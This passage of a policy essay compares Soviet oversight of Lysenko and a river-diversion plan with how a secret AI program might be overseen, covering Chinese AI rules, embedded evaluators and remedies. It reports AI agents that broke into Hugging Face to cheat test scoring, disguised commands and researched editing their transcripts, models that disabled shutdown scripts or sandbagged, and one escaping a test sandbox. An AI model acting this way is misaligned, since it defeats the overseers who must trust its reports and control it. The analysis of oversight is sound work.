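A change of leader was not enough to end either policy. Lysenko kept his influence after Stalin's death because Khrushchev supported him, and the river plan survived the deaths of Brezhnev in 1982 and Yuri Andropov in 1984. Both policies ended when a new leader had no commitment to them and some reason to break with his predecessor. The Academy inspected Lysenko's farm within months of Khrushchev's removal, and the river plan lasted 17 months under Gorbachev.

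Critics also needed an employer that the policy's supporters did not control. After 1948, Lysenko's allies ran the agricultural academy, the university departments and the main genetics institute, so a biologist who tested his claims usually worked for someone who supported them. Yuly Kerkis, a geneticist at that institute, had tested the claim that grafting one tomato onto another changes its descendants. His results were clearly negative, and Lysenko forced him out. By contrast, the water ministry was rich and powerful but could not dismiss a mathematician at the Academy.

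Publication made criticism harder to ignore, as Stankov's letter shows, but it worked slowly against a determined patron. Lysenko kept much of his power for 11 years after the *Botanical Journal* printed its 20 articles. Secrecy also limited what scientists knew and could publish. Soviet officials often treated environmental data as a state secret, according to *Russia's Impending Ecological Disaster*, and even specialist journals had trouble printing it. Critics of the river project had an advantage because so many institutes had worked on the design that hundreds of scientists could see the ministry's assumptions.

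Officials could not alter the evidence from the Caspian, because anyone with a gauge on the shore could see the water rising, whatever had been forecast. The harm from Lysenko's methods was harder to detect because it was spread across thousands of farms that already suffered from drought, bad management and false reporting. Some successful breeders made it harder still. Borinskaya and colleagues describe how Pavel Luk'ianenko, a student of Vavilov's, used genetics to develop a high-yielding wheat, then told the 1948 session that he owed it to Lysenko's school. Because the wheat did yield well, it looked like proof that Lysenko's theory worked.

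Even so, scientists outside biology had enough information to object. Yuli Khariton, the chief designer at the Soviet Union's main nuclear weapons laboratory, signed the 1955 letter. He could read Lysenko's articles and ask colleagues in genetics what was wrong with them. Biologists could not have checked his laboratory's work in the same way, because they had no access to its reports and the laboratory did not officially exist.

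## Could these channels oversee a secret AI program?

Suppose a government is building AI models that could cause great harm, and only cleared staff and a few leaders know about them. Outsiders could not check the program, just as Soviet biologists could not check Khariton's weapons laboratory. Any warning would have to come from the program's own staff or from the party, police and military officials who supervise them.

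No one has published evidence that China has such a program for the most advanced models. Its best-known models come from companies, which let anyone download many of them. The public evidence about military AI concerns smaller projects. In November 2024, for example, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had used a free model from the American company Meta to build a chatbot for military intelligence. A large program would be hard to hide completely because it would need many thousands of advanced chips and the electricity to run them. But outsiders who found the building would still not know what its models could do.

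### Four dangers

The leaders responsible for such a program would need to hear about at least four kinds of danger:

- A model could escape its operators' control, for example by giving itself permissions that nobody meant it to have or by resisting a shutdown.
- A spy, an employee or a model could steal the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model.
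- Staff could start relying on a model inside the laboratory, perhaps to write code for its successor, before they know whether it is safe.
- A director could hide a bad test result, or a model could recognize a test and behave better than usual.

Chinese officials know about most of these dangers. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately underperformed on a test, or broke into real outside systems to raise a test score. It also warns that flaws in computing equipment could let someone steal a model's weights.

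The existing channels are best prepared to detect theft. Security officers could track copies of a model much as the KGB tracked secret papers. Unsafe use inside the laboratory is harder to notice because the director may have approved it, in which case nobody has broken a rule. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside tests just before a model's release come too late, since some of the worst risks arise while a company is using the model internally. A secret program might never release anything, so its overseers would have to look for these risks during development.

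### What China's AI rules cover

China's most developed control on AI applies when a company offers a model to the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A technical standard sets a minimum of 1,000 test questions, at least 90 percent of which the model must answer acceptably. Most of the questions concern forbidden content, discrimination and privacy. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public.

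Enforcement has also concentrated on content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes tougher enforcement in 2026 to new industry-specific rules and the requirement to label AI-generated material. Regulators began to address more autonomous systems on May 8, 2026, when they issued joint guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes the guidelines as a departure from years of attention to filing, content and data. The guidelines tell developers to better detect and block improper behavior by agents, and they list "operational loss of control" among the risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

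Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if critical infrastructure is involved. A laboratory would probably have to report a model that escaped and damaged other systems, but not an alarming test result. China's Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, which makes its own rules.

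TC260's framework includes guidance for developers at the research stage, but it is voluntary. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, explains this in CCTV News's *AI Safety Governance Upgraded Again* (2026) and adds that regulators could still assess companies against it. In CCTV News's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses on These Areas* (2026), a researcher at a state institute describes three layers of checking: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. An official of the internet regulator's technical center admits in the same report that China still lacks routine expert testing of safety guardrails, contaminated training data and back doors in software.

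The framework also criticizes closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, because their safety mechanisms are hard for outsiders to audit. A secret state model would have the same problem.

Ethics rules from December 2023 also apply inside laboratories. They require institutions that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up a review committee of at least seven people, including some from outside the institution. Outside experts must also review a few kinds of project, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. This is the closest thing in the published rules to a check on a model before anyone uses it.

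Since the early 2000s, China has handled emergencies through a system called "One Plan, Three Systems", which combines emergency plans with institutions, procedures and laws. The government added AI safety to its national emergency plan in February 2025. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes that China build on this by testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding in advance how to respond to each result. Without such tests, the emergency response could not begin until somebody reported a problem.

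China also has an official counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which is a network of existing universities and laboratories, not a regulator. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees it as a way for foreigners to discuss shared catastrophic risks with Chinese experts. In July 2026, Chinese authorities were building a safety benchmark for AI models, but the concerns Chen (2026) mentions in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* are leaked data and false answers.

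| Rule or body | Models used only inside a laboratory | Military models |
|---|---|---|
| Filing before public release | Exempt | Exempt unless offered to the public |
| Cybersecurity incident reports | Covered after serious damage | Separate military rules |
| Safety framework | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary guidance from a civilian committee |
| Ethics review | Covered if the research is sensitive | No published account of how it works |
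| Emergency planning | Covered once somebody reports an emergency | Depends on the military's own command |
| AI Safety and Development Association | No power to demand access | No power to demand access |

Secret rules may fill some of these gaps, especially in the armed forces. But under the published rules, a developer could build a dangerous model and use it for years inside a laboratory without showing it to a regulator.

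Companies disclose little even about the models they release. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and only nine of those results were available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately and shown them to officials. Foreigners can also test released models themselves, which they could not do with a secret model. In one such test in August 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British AI Security Institute test environment.

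### Five inspectors and one leader

A secret Chinese program would probably have several overseers, such as a party committee, security officers, discipline inspectors, military representatives and a panel of cleared scientists. Suppose each of these five misses a danger half the time. If their misses are independent, the probability that all five miss it is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3 percent, so together even mediocre inspectors would provide good protection.

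Their misses may share a cause, however. Everyone in the program may know, for example, that the leader wants a model finished by the next party congress. Suppose that this knowledge accounts for half of each inspector's misses, so that it silences all five a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, each inspector misses one danger in three, which keeps the individual miss rate at one half. The chance that all five miss is then

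0.5 × 0.5 + 0.75 × (1/3)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.25.

These inputs are illustrative, and no one knows how large the shared part would be in a real program. Under the formula, adding five more inspectors of the same kind would leave the chance of a miss at 25 percent, while adding one evaluator who is unaffected by the leader's wishes, but otherwise just as mediocre, would cut it to about 13 percent.

### The advantages of internal oversight

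Internal overseers could have much better technical access than outsiders. A government can order a laboratory to hand over the model, the full training records and every failed experiment, and the director cannot refuse by claiming they are trade secrets. Soviet military representatives had similar access to weapons factories.

These channels could also stop the work. A party committee that leads its institute could order the staff to shut down a dangerous model the day it was discovered, whereas an outside evaluator can usually only publish the finding and hope that somebody acts.

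Secrecy can be a safety measure. A detailed public report on how a model helped design a weapon could teach others to do it, and a report on how researchers made a model more capable could speed up a rival. Private companies make the same argument. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

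China's leaders also have their own strong reason to want warnings. Xi told a conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote that the core aim of the previous year's safety framework had changed from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, according to China Daily. The party purges generals for disloyalty, so it is unlikely to want an AI that ignores its orders. If Dimitrov is right that communist rulers have been good at learning about threats to their power, China's leaders might also be good at learning about an AI that threatens theirs.

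That last argument is strong on motive but weaker on information. Many people can see unrest, but only the few specialists who built a model would see the early signs that it was getting out of control.

Stalin's tolerance of physicists during the bomb project is a weak precedent for overseeing a secret AI program. A faulty bomb would have failed its test, but a dangerous AI model could do everything its operators asked extremely well before it did something else. Its good performance would make its patrons less willing to hear a warning.

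### Why the warnings might fail

Most people in the program would gain from finishing it. The director would get a promotion, the party secretary would share the credit, and the military customer would get a powerful new tool. If the leadership believed it was in a race with the United States, every delay would also seem to help an enemy. A skeptic could easily dismiss a warning as a foreign idea. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, recounts that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to run into the kind of risk that American companies describe, and suggested that developers may need to speed up to feel it.

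Scientists who objected to a secret program would have no safe place to take their objections. A researcher at Anthropic quit and publicly warned that AI developers believe the technology could kill everyone within a decade. Someone who left a secret state program and gave the same warning could go to prison for revealing that the program existed. Soviet complainants often suffered retaliation even for reporting ordinary workplace fraud.

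Secrecy also limits how many people can judge the evidence. Suppose that 300 people have clearance and 30 of them understand the models well enough to assess a strange test result. If 27 of those 30 work on the models, only three are left to review their colleagues' work, and those three may have trained under the same professors as the others. Party and security officials would then have to rely on the program's own scientists, as the Central Committee relied on the power ministry's word about Chernobyl.

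The evidence itself may be hard to interpret. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Prendergast's yes-men could slant a report on such evidence without lying, by choosing the more comfortable of two reasonable interpretations.

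Even an accurate warning might change nothing. If the leader reads it and orders the work to continue, no journalist will ask why, no investor will sell shares, and no opponent will raise the decision in an election. The leader will face consequences only if the harm occurs, and by then it may be too late to act on the warning.

These weaknesses matter less for detecting the theft of a model's weights, because security officers want to catch thieves and no leader wants his weights stolen. The channels would be much less reliable for judging whether a model the leader had already approved was safe to use.

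### AI as the ruler's informant

Writers disagree about whether AI itself could solve the ruler's information problem. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI could let a central government process huge amounts of information, something dictatorships used to do badly. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 article in Foreign Affairs, that AI could instead feed rulers' delusions. A machine learning system finds patterns in the data it receives, so if frightened citizens and officials hide what they think, the system learns from their pretense. The ruler may mistake its output for objective confirmation, and new policies based on that output then distort the next round of data.

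Experiments by another political scientist, Eddie Yang, support part of this argument. Yang trained AI on Chinese data to identify content for censorship, and found that it became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased. More data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem. But data from freer countries improved the system, so a ruler can partly overcome the problem by using such data.

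Leaders can also use data that is recorded automatically, without relying on frightened subordinates. China's air monitors gave Beijing a more accurate picture of pollution than local officials had given, and the computer records of an AI laboratory could similarly show leaders what was happening there. An AI system that read every test log might report a danger that no employee dared to mention. However, somebody in the program would have to choose the system and write its instructions, and the system might itself be one of the models under suspicion.

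### Outside evaluators in American companies

Outside scrutiny of AI laboratories is also new and incomplete. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could cheat on the test.

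Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They took no fee but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine and excluded a later break-in to its systems, its own investigation and its planned fixes. It could also remove any nonpublic information except the general terms of the arrangement. METR reported that it had pointed out any removals that were important to its conclusions.

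The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised some of its commands. An internal inspector with six days and three people would have had the same trouble.

METR acknowledges that its dependence on good relations with AI companies affected its work. Its staff worried that the investigation might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, although METR stands by its conclusions. China's resident discipline teams face a similar pressure because they also have to get along with the people they inspect. But METR disclosed the pressure publicly, so readers can allow for it. The team also got better evidence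 during the investigation. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but after the team pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited it back twice and supplied more data.

American companies have since agreed to longer visits by "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company for weeks or months:

| Evaluator | Team and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | 3 people, 6 days | Records from dates OpenAI chose | OpenAI could redact nonpublic information |
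| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | 6 people | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | 6 people, 4 months | Agreed areas of training, testing and internal use | Can explain the limits of its access |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 | 6 weeks | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | Plans to report to the company and the public |

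Anthropic's terms are more generous. The METR team has company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasizes that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. But in METR's report of November 5 on the speed of AI research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers had to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

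OpenAI announced its terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Apollo Research's agreement, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), lets Apollo's staff tell the public about the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce, a nonprofit, described its narrower assignment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

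OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the company had not kept its promise.

Gyges criticized the whole arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), a month before METR's team moved in. The essay argues that METR has too few staff, that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access whenever it likes. The last objection is the most serious, because an evaluator who could lose access at any time has a reason to soften its criticism. METR had noticed a similar weakness in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered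 four American developers, any of which could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

From January 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). China has not proposed embedded monitors of this kind, though its standards let developers hire third parties to assess their models.

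Embedded evaluators therefore have some of the weaknesses of Soviet and Chinese inspectors, and less power to stop the work. Unlike those inspectors, they have the right to tell the public something, even if it is only that the company withheld the evidence. Journalists, competitors, courts and legislators can then ask for more.

### Secret programs in democracies

A democracy that ran a secret AI program would give up much of this advantage. Evaluators with security clearances could not publish their findings, and employees who spoke to reporters could face prosecution. Only a few legislators and their staff might know the program existed, and they would depend on briefings from the people who ran it.

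The US Central Intelligence Agency's secret detention and interrogation program, which began in 2002, shows how such briefings can fail. In December 2014, the Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of its investigation, which concluded that the agency had repeatedly given inaccurate information to the White House, Congress and the agency's own inspector general. The agency admitted mistakes but denied systematically misleading anyone.

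The agency's overseers had enough independence to read millions of pages of its records and publish their conclusions against its wishes. No Soviet or Chinese inspectorate has done this to a program that the country's leader supported at the time. But the accurate account took 12 years to appear, and a dangerous AI model might cause harm sooner than that.

### Partial remedies

A government that insisted on secrecy could still improve its internal channels. It could have two rival teams test the same AI model, with each team working for a different ministry and earning rewards for the faults it found. The American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore similarly review each other's warheads in secret. To test the teams, the government could plant known faults in some models. A team that found 12 of 20 planted faults would probably miss at least 40 percent of real ones, since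 real faults are likely to be harder to find.

Regular tests of this kind would also provide a way to reward evaluators for accuracy without waiting for a disaster. But both teams would still depend on the leader, and both might keep quiet about a fault in his favorite model.

Another option is a protected route for engineers to send warnings to an office outside the program. That office would have to get a written answer from experts who had not worked on the model, and work on the dangerous part could stop until they replied. China's 2025 law protecting people who report public health emergencies is a partial precedent.

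Anonymity would be hard to preserve. If only four people ran a test, the director would soon guess which of them had reported it. The office would have to protect the person's career as well as hide their name, and it would need enough power to stand up to the program's patron. Soviet inspectors who gained that much power often lost it.

Automatic computing records would depend less on anyone's courage. Equipment could record every large training run, the number of chips it used and any copying of the weights, then send the data straight to the capital, as China's pollution monitors do. Inspectors could compare the records with the electricity bill to find undeclared runs. The records would be good evidence of theft or unauthorized work, but inspectors could learn little from them about whether a model was deceiving its testers.

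The agents at OpenAI extensively researched how to alter their own transcripts, so the recording equipment would have to be out of reach of both the models and the director. Otherwise, an inspector in the capital might read a record that the suspect had edited.

A leader would have the least influence over foreign inspectors, but states seldom let foreigners near their secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union allowed it under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles. For 13 years, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk and checked what came out of its gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The Americans could verify the ban without seeing how the Votkinsk factory built its other missiles.

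AI evaluators have begun to test methods that could serve a similar purpose. In a pilot with AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits, Google had an evaluator test a model without showing the company the questions. Its researchers suggested that the method would matter most for cybersecurity tests and evaluations by governments. Two rival governments could use something like it to test each other's models while revealing less about the model or the test.

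China and the United States are far from this level of cooperation. The two countries agreed at a 2026 summit on a channel for reporting AI-related incidents. But Thorbecke notes that when a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Beijing declined a call on an existing crisis line. An incident channel also works only after something has gone wrong. Inspectors could arrive earlier, but a government would first have to admit that it had a program.
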